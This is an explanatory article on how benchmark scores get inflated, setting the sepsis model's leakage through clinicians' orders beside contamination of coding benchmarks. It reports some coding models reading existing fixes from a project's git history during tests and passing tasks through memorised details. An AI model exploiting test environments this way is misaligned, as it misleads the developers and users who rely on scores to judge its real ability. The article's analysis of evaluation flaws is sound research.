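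A score can be reproducible and still too high as a measure of ability. Mavrin came within 0.3 points of OpenAI's figure on SWE-bench Verified. But in early 2026 OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported that all the models it had examined had seen some of the benchmark's problems and solutions in training, and that models did better on problems they had seen. OpenAI stopped publishing scores on the benchmark.

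## How can a test score draw on information the model would not have in use?

Leakage is information in a test that gives away the answer but would be absent or useless when people need the system. One form occurs when a benchmark's solutions appear in a model's training data. Another affected the Epic Sepsis Model, whose scores rose after doctors began to suspect sepsis, because their suspicions left traces in the patient's record.

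### How a doctor's suspicion enters the score

A hypothetical patient becomes confused and starts breathing fast at noon. A doctor suspects sepsis, orders a blood culture to look for bacteria, and prescribes antibiotics. Both orders enter the electronic record, and version 1 of the ESM uses medications and procedures as inputs, so its next score, up to 20 minutes later, is higher and sets off an alert. At two o'clock the patient's measurements meet the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who later reviews the records finds an alert more than an hour and a half before sepsis "began" and counts it as a successful early warning, although the doctor had prescribed antibiotics before the alert.

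Kamran and colleagues tested how much the ESM's accuracy depended on cases like this. They took the model's scores from 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. For each stay they kept the highest score from before a cut-off time, and they repeated the calculation with progressively earlier cut-offs. Sensitivity and PPV are for Michigan's alert threshold of 6.

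| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A "sign of treatment" was an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, staff had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria, the point at which a standard evaluation stops counting scores. When scores from after those orders were excluded, the model's PPV was 5%, about the same as the share of all stays that involved sepsis, so staff would have found as many cases by picking patients at random.

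When the researchers counted scores only up to the first blood culture order, the AUROC was 0.53, but when they counted up to the first order for fluids, it was 0.61, hardly different from 0.62. Doctors may order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, whereas fewer than a third of the patients with sepsis had any order for fluids. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, says in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that some of the model's data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

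The same model's AUROC on the same patients ranged from 0.47 to 0.87, depending on the cut-off time for counting its scores. Michigan's 2021 figure and Epic's both fall within that range, so a difference in timing alone could have produced the whole gap between them, though that doesn't show that Epic counted late scores.

### Less help from doctors, or just less data?

Early scores also rest on less information. The record of a typical patient with sepsis held 22 orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time the patient met the sepsis criteria. Any model would probably do worse with so much less information, even one whose inputs did not reflect the doctors' suspicions.

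Kamran and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by splitting the stays with sepsis into five groups, according to how many orders were on record when treatment began. In every group, the model did worse on predictions made before treatment than on predictions made before the patient met the sepsis criteria, though the gap was smaller in groups with more orders. This is only weak evidence for leakage, because even in the group with the most orders, the later cut-off gave the model more data than the earlier one.

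For the other, more informative check, the researchers built a simple comparison model of the same statistical type, using vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Moving the cut-off back from the sepsis criteria to the first sign of treatment lowered its AUROC from 0.60 to 0.51, a loss of 9 points, while the ESM lost 15. The comparison model did not use orders, so its loss must have some other cause, such as sparser records. If that cause also took 9 points from the ESM, orders account for about 6 of the ESM's 15. They could account for more or less than that, because the comparison model's AUROC could not fall much further before reaching 0.5, the score of a model with no information.

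The scoring method may also have lowered both models' results. It used the highest score from each stay before the cut-off. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within 5 hours of arriving, while patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, which could give the model many more chances to score them highly. That might be how the ESM ended up slightly below 0.5, which seems to mean it did worse than guessing. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that cutting off the scores changes which predictions the test covers and how common the outcome is, so the drop doesn't directly measure what the clinicians contributed.

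The Michigan study is therefore good evidence that version 1 gave staff little or no help before they had acted, but much weaker evidence about how much of the model's apparent accuracy came from their orders.

Records of what staff do can be very predictive. Yang and colleagues cite research on about 42.9 million hospitalisations, in which models used only administrative information and the care team's activity. Without laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, these models came close to the published accuracy of models that used the full record. A hospital looking only at the AUROC might not tell the two kinds of model apart.

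Version 2 of the ESM, in which Epic reduced the reliance on antibiotic orders, seems to depend much less on staff having acted. Yang and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 at several hospitals for scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the range fell only to 0.80 to 0.90. Their study defined sepsis differently from Michigan's, so the 2-point loss isn't strictly comparable with version 1's 15-point loss. Still, the small loss suggests that the record often contains signs of sepsis before anyone orders a test, and that version 1 was bad at finding them.

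### Eight kinds of leakage

Leakage is a common error in research that uses machine learning. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found reports of it affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. They also reran studies in which complex models had seemed to predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, the decades-old method behind version 1 of the ESM. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models were not meaningfully better than logistic regression.

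They sort leakage into eight types in three groups, which DataEval's *Data Leakage*, a page of software documentation, summarises roughly like this:

| Group | Type | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training and test data mixed | No test set | The developer tests the model on the data it learned from |
| | Shared pre-processing | Steps such as filling in missing values use the test cases too |
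| | Shared feature selection | The developer chooses inputs with the help of the test cases |
| | Duplicates | The same case is in both the training and the test data |
| Illegitimate features | Illegitimate features | An input stands in for the outcome, or isn't available before it |
| Test data unlike real use | Temporal leakage | Test cases are older than some of the training data |
| | Non-independence | Both sets include the same units, such as the same patients |
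| | Sampling bias | The test cases don't represent the population of interest |

The ESM's problem is one of illegitimate features, which are inputs a model shouldn't use. A model that predicts high blood pressure shouldn't have blood pressure drugs among its inputs, because doctors prescribe them after the diagnosis. Antibiotic orders pose much the same problem for predicting sepsis. Errors of this kind can spread through a whole field. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Princeton University's running list of affected research, includes a review of 171 papers on law that found problems in 156, including illegitimate features.

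Yang and colleagues would call the sepsis case a shortcut rather than leakage. They use "leakage" only for information that arrived after the prediction, such as a diagnosis code that the hospital adds at discharge, whereas an antibiotic order is already in the record when the ESM calculates its next score. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters in practice because the usual leakage check is to freeze the record as it stood at each prediction and make sure nothing later got in. The ESM could pass that check and still be useless as an early warning. Whether an input is legitimate depends on the model's job. Antibiotic orders are a good input for a model that ranks patients already in treatment for sepsis by how sick they will get.

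### Benchmark solutions in the training data

Contamination, in which a model's training data include test questions or answers, is a large-scale version of the duplicates that Kapoor and Narayanan describe. The programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified was almost certain to have this problem. It gives a model a bug report from one of 12 public software projects on GitHub, along with the code as it stood before the repair, and the model has to write its own repair. The result is then checked with tests written for the original repair. Everything needed to answer the questions was already public, in projects that AI developers widely use as training data. Most of the repairs date from before 2023, while the training data of nearly all leading models run into 2024 or later, so this is temporal leakage too.

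OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company looked for contamination. It had GPT-5 question OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the correct repair and up to 15 turns to get the other model to produce it, and for the strongest cases another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the bug report, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could produce the new line of code and its position in the file from a task's identification number alone.

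OpenAI gave examples rather than a count, but Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide a count in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They revealed each bug report to a model piece by piece, without showing it any code, and human experts judged whether its replies included details that weren't in the prompt. Every model they tested showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the repair or the tests on more than 18%. The lower figure is more convincing because naming the right file counts towards the 65%, and a model that knows a project well might work out the file from the bug report.

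Remembering a repair doesn't necessarily raise a model's score, since the model might have solved the problem anyway. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect by removing the contaminated tasks. They first checked whether a model had trained on a project by giving it snippets of the project's code that stopped just before a rare, unpredictable word. A model that repeatedly supplies the right word has very probably trained on the code. They then checked whether the repair was still part of the project when the model's training data ended. For most of the leading systems, only 174 of the 500 tasks were clean.

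On the clean tasks, the ten best systems on the public leaderboard lost between 5.2% and 11.8% of their original scores. Their average fell 6.4 points, from 73.4% to 67.0%. But the clean tasks were also harder. 15% of them would take an engineer more than an hour, compared with 9% of the full set. If every system had kept its original success rate at each level of difficulty, the average would still have fallen by about 2.9 points. That leaves about 3.5 points for contamination, and even that estimate is uncertain because there were so few clean tasks.

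Older models depended much more on memory. Wu and colleagues report a relative drop of 42.5% for a model from 2023 and 5.2% for one from 2025. They also found that higher-scoring systems tended to lose less, so the benchmark was still a fair guide to progress even though its scores were too high.

Chen and colleagues got larger effects by disguising the code instead of removing tasks. In their version, a class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite, and functions appear in a new order, but the program behaves as before and has the same bug. Four models lost between 6.0 and 14.4 points, though they tested the model that lost 14.4 points only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall. GPT-5.4-mini went from 46.8% to 35.6%. Most of the drop came from the new names, and rewording the bug report made almost no difference.

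Strange names might make code harder for anyone to understand, so the researchers needed a control, as the Michigan team did when it built a model without orders. They ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks that people had created after the model's release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, which suggests that the disguise hurts only when the model remembers the original. But 19 is a small number. If the disguise had reduced the model's successes by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved only four or five fewer tasks, and chance variation could easily hide a difference that small.

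Some of this familiarity also helps in real use. Several of the 12 projects, such as the web framework Django, are used all over the world, and a programmer who builds a website with Django benefits from a model's familiarity with its code. The model has an unfair advantage only where it has memorized the particular repair.

### Answers within reach during the test

A model can also find the answer during the test. GitHub projects use a program called Git, which stores every change made to the code. If the testers copy a project for the model and forget to delete the changes made after the bug report, the model can find the repair in the same folder as the bug.

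IQuest-Coder, a model with 40 billion parameters, appeared to beat much larger models on SWE-bench. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, a developer known as Xeophon discovered that the test environment had contained the complete code history and that the model had read existing solutions there. The cause was apparently a set-up mistake. SWE-bench's maintainers had earlier found the same flaw in their own software, which was supposed to hide later changes but didn't. They said only recent models had started to use it.

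The same problem arose with SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied fixes from a project's history. After the index switched to a different test, OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's agent with Claude Opus 4.8.

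A model with internet access can also find answers online during the test. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes this "search-time contamination", which inflates scores even on benchmarks that were clean when written. Sometimes the question contains the answer. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 manual check of SWE-bench, in which 32.67% of the successful repairs were for problems whose bug report or comments already contained the solution.

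In Kapoor and Narayanan's scheme, an existing repair that the model can look up is an illegitimate feature, like the antibiotic orders, because nobody has the repair before somebody has written it. In practice, the distinction can be unclear. If a company's program fails because of a bug in an old version of Django, a good engineer would look up how Django's developers fixed it. Doing this on the test is cheating only because the test is supposed to measure whether the model can repair a bug that nobody has repaired yet.

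### Passing the tests without solving the problem

SWE-bench and its successors count a task as solved if the code passes a set of hidden tests. A model can pass them with an incomplete repair if the tests don't check everything the bug report asked for. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, in which reviewers found such loose tests in 9.4% of tasks and an automated review found them in 4.1%. The Decoder cites Epoch AI's finding that test environments sometimes have serious bugs that let a model get credit without doing the work.

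A grader that is too lenient doesn't leak information from the test to the model, so it doesn't fit any of Kapoor and Narayanan's eight types of leakage very well. The closest parallel in the sepsis case is Epic's billing-based definition of sepsis. Predicting the bill and passing the tests both differ slightly from what users want.

Bad tests can also make scores too low. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests call a function named "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentions, so a correct repair fails if it uses another name. OpenAI judged the 82 tasks, which make up 16% of the benchmark, extremely hard or impossible to pass, so a model that relied on skill alone would struggle to score much above 84%.

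Contamination can let a model pass tests that require details the task description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning referred to Django adding a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and its solution included one. So the model got credit for a task that a more capable programmer who didn't remember Django's release notes would probably have failed.

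SWE-Bench Pro seems to have the same mixture of problems. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks are broken, yet the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 70% of the tasks are sound, the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark, whether through loose tests, good guesses, memory or copying.

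### What replaced SWE-bench Verified

No single benchmark has taken over. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 because its own check had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there. It withdrew the recommendation in July after the audit and didn't name a successor. Artificial Analysis switched to DeepSWE, a test from the company Datacurve.

Cognition designed *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) to fix the grading. Open-source maintainers wrote the criteria, which cover the code's design as well as whether it works, and a solution that fails an essential criterion gets zero. The best model in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Cognition sells the coding agent Devin, so it has a commercial interest in what its benchmark rewards.

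Developers also rely more on tests that they write and do not publish. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI launched in April 2026 with a reported score of 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE. In the announcement, OpenAI compared this score only with its previous model's 68.5% and did not describe what the benchmark contains or how it had checked the benchmark.

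### Where the comparison with sepsis holds, and which checks work

The ESM and a contaminated coding model both get credit for information that other people supplied. That information is missing when users most need help, before a doctor suspects sepsis or anyone has fixed the bug.

After release, doctors still order antibiotics and version 1 of the ESM still produces high scores soon afterwards, so a hospital that tested the model on its own completed stays could get an AUROC near 0.87 year after year and never notice that the alerts came too late. A company that uses a contaminated model on its private code, however, has a fair chance of noticing the problem, because memorised repairs don't help there and the model does worse than it did on the benchmark.

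Hospitals are much better placed to investigate this than outsiders studying an AI developer's model. Michigan Medicine had the time of every order and every score, so it could work out what information was available to the model at each moment. AI developers generally don't disclose their training data, so outsiders have to infer from a model's answers what it was trained on.

A time cut-off detects the kind of leakage seen with sepsis, as long as it is set at the first sign that clinicians suspect sepsis and not at the diagnosis. Even then, some leakage may remain, because a worried nurse may measure a patient's temperature more often before anyone orders a test. Yang and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with several cut-offs. They also suggest running the model silently at first, since alerts that staff can see may change the treatment that the test uses as its marker.

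Time cut-offs can also stop a model from looking up answers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how its testers delete all project history from after the bug report and block network access. These steps don't remove answers the model may have learned in training.

Contamination is harder to detect. Searching the web for the test questions misses a lot of it, because developers train on far more than a search engine can find. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) studied MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam, and found that on science and technology questions, such searches missed about 38 percentage points of the memorisation that showed in the models' behaviour. *Cross-Context Verification* proposes giving a model the same problem in several separate sessions, on the theory that a remembered solution will be the same each time and a newly reasoned one will vary.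 But a model could presumably also repeat its solution to an easy problem with one obvious fix, even if it had never seen the problem before.

The most reliable remedy is to write new tests after the model's training cutoff, which anyone with the expertise can do. *Autonomous Research Agents* treats this as the only lasting fix. But a lower score on new tests doesn't prove contamination. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.27% of the newer tasks that Chen and colleagues used, but much of that difference could be because the newer tasks are harder. To estimate the effect of contamination, testers need new tasks that match the old ones in difficulty, or two versions of the same task. New tests also become outdated quickly, because once they are public they can end up in the next model's training data.

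Held-out private questions stay useful for longer, and comparing a model's scores on public and private questions of the same kind can expose contamination. But private questions don't help when a model recognises a test and behaves differently in it, and they make the developer's figure harder to check. Ganhotra notes that in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic added footnotes mentioning signs of memorisation to their scores on public benchmarks. Nobody outside OpenAI can look for such signs in Expert-SWE, as a reader can in a public benchmark.

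## How far can the choice of metric and test conditions move a score?

Two honest teams can test the same model, with no leakage, and publish very different scores. One team may count each patient once while the other counts every alert, or one may give the model better tools and more attempts at each question. Such choices moved one sepsis model's AUROC by 33 points. They probably also explain why OpenAI and Epoch AI published scores of 32% and 11% for the same model on the same mathematics benchmark.

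### One sepsis model, three AUROCs

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (June 2026), researchers at Tufts Medical Center and two Dutch university hospitals scored version 2 of the ESM in three ways on the same patients. They used 31,951 hospitalisations, including emergency visits, at three Boston-area hospitals between August and October 2024. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 (3.3%). The model ran silently, so its alerts couldn't influence treatment. The researchers defined sepsis as Epic had when developing version 2, which avoids the dispute over definitions that complicated the Michigan test.

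Clinical researchers usually reduce each hospitalisation to a single score. The Tufts team took the highest score from the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score from the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each correct one.

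The researchers then judged the predictions hour by hour, which is closer to what ward staff experience. Starting two hours after admission, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight. They repeated this every hour and averaged the results. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each correct one.

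Many hospitals mute a patient's alert for some hours after staff judge it to be false. When the researchers simulated eight hours of muting after every alert, the AUROC fell again, to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suspect that early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, silence the alert that would have come shortly before onset.

The single-score method gives a higher AUROC partly because picking out the eight hours before sepsis requires knowing when sepsis began, which nobody at the bedside knows in advance. Suppose a patient sets off alerts on Monday morning and develops sepsis on Tuesday night. By the eight-hour standard the Monday alerts were false, but the calculation leaves them out because they fall outside the window. The same alerts would count as a false alarm for a patient who never develops sepsis.

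The 0.62 figure also depends on a choice of method, and it would be a mistake to treat it as the true one. The researchers weighted each hour by its number of observations rather than its number of sepsis cases, so later hours affect the average a good deal even though they have few cases (72% began within 12 hours of admission). Other teams have found much smaller drops. A study of 227,091 hospitalisations at four hospital systems found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 per hospitalisation and 0.75 to 0.85 per prediction, with a 12-hour horizon. Another team tested a copy of version 2 adapted to its own hospital's patients and found AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.84.

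The PPV fell partly because the unit of counting changed from the hospital stay to roughly the hour. A patient without sepsis whose score stays high for ten hours counts as one false alert by the first method and about ten by the second. The first method suits a hospital whose software alerts staff once per stay, and the second fits better if the software repeats the alert.

### What a worthless model would score

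Taking each patient's highest score creates another problem, which a short calculation can show. Suppose that a model is worthless and its scores are random numbers, each independent of the others. One patient receives n scores and another receives m. Put all n + m scores in one pile, and each is equally likely to be the highest. The chance that the highest one belongs to the first patient is therefore

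P = n / (n + m)

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. If a worthless model produces random scores and each patient is judged by their highest one, its AUROC is n / (n + m), where n is the number of scores each patient with sepsis gets and m is the number each of the others gets. That equals 0.5 only when n and m are the same.

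In the Michigan data that Kamran and colleagues used, patients with sepsis had a median of 5 hours before onset, while the others had a median of 86 hours in hospital. With three scores an hour, that is 15 draws against 258, so random numbers would give an AUROC of about 0.05. The ESM's 0.62 for the period before onset looks much better against that baseline than against 0.5. When the researchers counted every score up to discharge, patients with sepsis had more draws than the others, because they stayed for a median of 268 hours. Random numbers would then give 0.76, which makes the model's 0.87 look less impressive.

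This is only an illustration, because a patient's real scores are correlated over time. The score at 3:20 is usually close to the score at 3:00, and a frail patient with kidney failure may score higher than a healthy one all week. If scores never changed during a stay, its length wouldn't matter and a worthless model would again have an AUROC of 0.5. If its scores were replaced with new random ones once a day, a typical patient with sepsis would get one score and a typical patient without it about four, and the AUROC would be 0.2. The times also vary widely around the medians, and a quarter of the patients with sepsis took more than 37 hours to meet the criteria.

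When researchers stop counting at onset, taking the highest score probably understates how well the model ranks patients, though we can't say by how much at Michigan. Kamran and colleagues took this method from the 2021 Michigan study, so the well-known 0.63 may also be somewhat too low. Independent evaluators' choices can affect a score too, and this one probably worked against Epic.

At Tufts the bias may have gone the other way. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, so they had less time to produce a high score than a patient with a full eight-hour window before onset. If the scores were random numbers, the patient with eight hours would have a higher top score than a patient who stayed 4.7 hours with probability 8 / (8 + 4.7), or 0.63. But a quarter of the patients without sepsis stayed for more than 30 hours, where the same calculation gives 0.21 or less, and many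 patients developed sepsis within eight hours of arriving, so they had a shorter window. Short stays may therefore explain less of the 0.86 than the medians suggest.

### Publishing the best of several versions

The same formula applies when a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes the best result. If all n versions are exactly as good as a rival's single entry and the scores differ only by luck, the developer's best score will be higher than the rival's with probability n / (n + 1). That is 67% with two versions, 91% with ten and 96% with 27.

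Shivalika Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private models on Chatbot Arena over three months, shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Google had ten private models there in the same period, and academic laboratories had none. Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena and then Arena, is a website where visitors type a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings much like those of chess players, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes.

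The formula gives the chance of winning but not the size of the lead, which the researchers and the website dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated the practice, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. They also tried it on the real site, where two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

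LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. LMArena's own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to win 51.6% of votes against an otherwise equal model. The gain shrinks further as new votes come in after the release. LMArena also points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap. The margins are about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap could easily arise by chance, but it was still enough to rank one copy above four other models.

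LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues more convincingly that a developer's versions usually differ in quality as well as luck, and that helping the developer find the best one is part of what a benchmark is for. If Meta trains 27 versions and releases the one that people like most, its users gain. The n / (n + 1) formula covers only the luck, and new votes can correct for that.

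However, the losing scores stay private. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, complained that LMArena skipped over this in its first reply. In his view, the site was encouraging developers to submit dozens of models and publish only the winner, and was hiding useful evidence about how good their models generally are. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Most of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and LMArena depends on people trusting its rankings.

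Private testing also gives developers data they can train on, because each version collects prompts from the site's visitors. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of such data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The data did little to improve its performance on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result may not hold for human voters.

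A developer gains less from luck by testing 27 versions than the formula implies, because versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that a developer with 27 related versions needs the same margin to prove its lead as one with 5 to 19 unrelated versions, depending on how similar the related versions are. They also examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on another site, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the lead was too small to be statistically significant even if the developer had tested only one version. Private testing hardly matters for such pairs, because their order was already mostly noise.

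Some of this inflation occurs even when every developer submits one model once. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, call it the winner's curse. The model at the top of a table is likely to be both good and lucky, so its score tends to be too high. For equally good models, the inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so a benchmark needs four times as many tasks to halve it. Their correction estimates the inflation by ranking the models again on random samples of the tasks.

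### The Llama 4 that topped the charts

Llama 4's leaderboard score had a more serious problem than luck, because it came from a different version of the model than the one people could download. Meta's launch announcement, which Willison reproduced, credited an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model with a rating of 1417 on LMArena, enough for second place. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

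LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The model's responses were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. When LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, the model dropped from second place to fifth. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters.

Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of versions of its models. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised models and that the entry had "Experimental" in its name. A separate rumour held that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, called this "simply not true" and blamed early faults in the services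 running the model for the uneven quality users reported.

According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Fortune (2026) writes that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores.

The rating of 1417 may well have been accurate for the model that earned it, but users couldn't get that model, so collecting more votes wouldn't have helped. Epic's figure was likewise correct for something other than what customers got. Not all of Meta's figures were far off, since Epoch AI's test of Maverick on GPQA Diamond roughly confirmed Meta's score.

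An independent tester, Artificial Analysis, at first scored the Llama 4 models too low. It gave no credit on multiple-choice questions when a model wrote "The best answer is A" instead of using the expected format. Accepting such answers raised the smaller model, Scout, from 36 to 43 on the tester's index, and Maverick from 49 to 50.

LMArena has since tightened its rules. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a score from private testing stays "preliminary" until the released model has received enough new votes. A developer that wants a score before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if it differs. Developers may still test several versions privately and withdraw those that score lower, which Singh and colleagues had wanted the site to ban.

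### Several attempts at the same question

A developer can also get a higher score from a single version by letting it try each question more than once. Pass@k is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one of k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 30% of the time on a single attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts (1 − 0.7⁵), so both figures accurately describe the same model.

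The jump is that large only if the model has a 30% chance of solving each question. If it always solves 30% of the questions and never solves the rest, five attempts give the same 30% as one. Real benchmarks fall between these two cases, so converting a pass@5 score into a single-attempt score requires the results for each question.

Whether pass@k is a fair measure depends on whether the user can tell which attempt succeeded. A mathematician with a proof checker can run a model a hundred times and keep the one proof that passes, but someone who asks for legal advice and gets five different responses has no way of telling which is right. Reaching the 83% would require an answer key they don't have, much as the single-score method at Tufts requires knowing when sepsis will begin.

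The formula also shows why frequent scoring produces so many false alarms. If each score independently had a 1% chance of triggering a false alert, a patient without sepsis who stayed 86 hours and was scored three times an hour would have more than a 90% chance of at least one. Correlation between scores makes the real figure lower, but a hospital can still learn little from a false alarm rate per score unless it also knows how many scores each patient gets.

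### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, according to The Decoder. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI compiled with more than 60 mathematicians, and most rival models scored about 2% on it. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released by then and got about 10%, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports.

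The two tests shared little besides the names of the model and the benchmark. OpenAI had used a prerelease version in December. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a different benchmark, had also tested the prerelease version. According to BusinessGhana, the foundation said that the public o3 "is a different model" and that every released setting used less computing power than the version it had tested. Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use.

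OpenAI had also let the December model use a lot of computing power on each problem. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to Dataconomy. Readers who looked closely at the results OpenAI published in December could also find a lower figure, which matched Epoch AI's 10%.

The problems had changed too. The two scores seem to come from a November 2024 edition with 180 problems and a February 2025 edition with 290. The change can't explain the whole gap if the larger set contained the smaller one. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 solved, and solving only those 45 would still give a score of 16% on the larger set.

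A similar gap appeared with o3-mini, a smaller model. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's figure of over 32%, for a version that could run Python code, with the 11% that Epoch AI got using its own harness. Both figures were for the model's high reasoning setting. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have had a better harness, used more computing power or tested on different problems, but said it lacked "full insight into their methods". Epoch AI built the benchmark and still couldn't explain the difference, so ordinary readers could not have explained it either.

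People grew more suspicious because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, and this funding became public only on the day o3 was announced. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had the solutions to all but a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing to hold back. An Epoch AI comment in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* mentions a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the material.

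OpenAI denied using the problems to develop o3, and nothing in the scores contradicts that. A model that had memorised the solutions would probably have scored well in Epoch AI's test too, although the released o3 was different enough to leave some doubt. But OpenAI, unlike its rivals, could study the problems, and a company can learn a lot from a test without training on it, by seeing which kinds of problems its model fails and working on those.

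Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update of 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. Of the 338 problems in the corrected set, 43 are in an especially hard group and only 12 are public. A correct response would have counted as a failure wherever the answer key was wrong, so the early scores may have been too low. Neither the 25% nor the 10% is comparable with a score on the corrected set.

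### Tools, effort and plumbing

The harness and the reasoning effort setting can change a score even when the model and the questions stay the same. Mavrin's scores for gpt-oss-20b on SWE-bench Verified differed by seven points between the medium and highest reasoning settings. A report that named the model but not the setting could have given either score.

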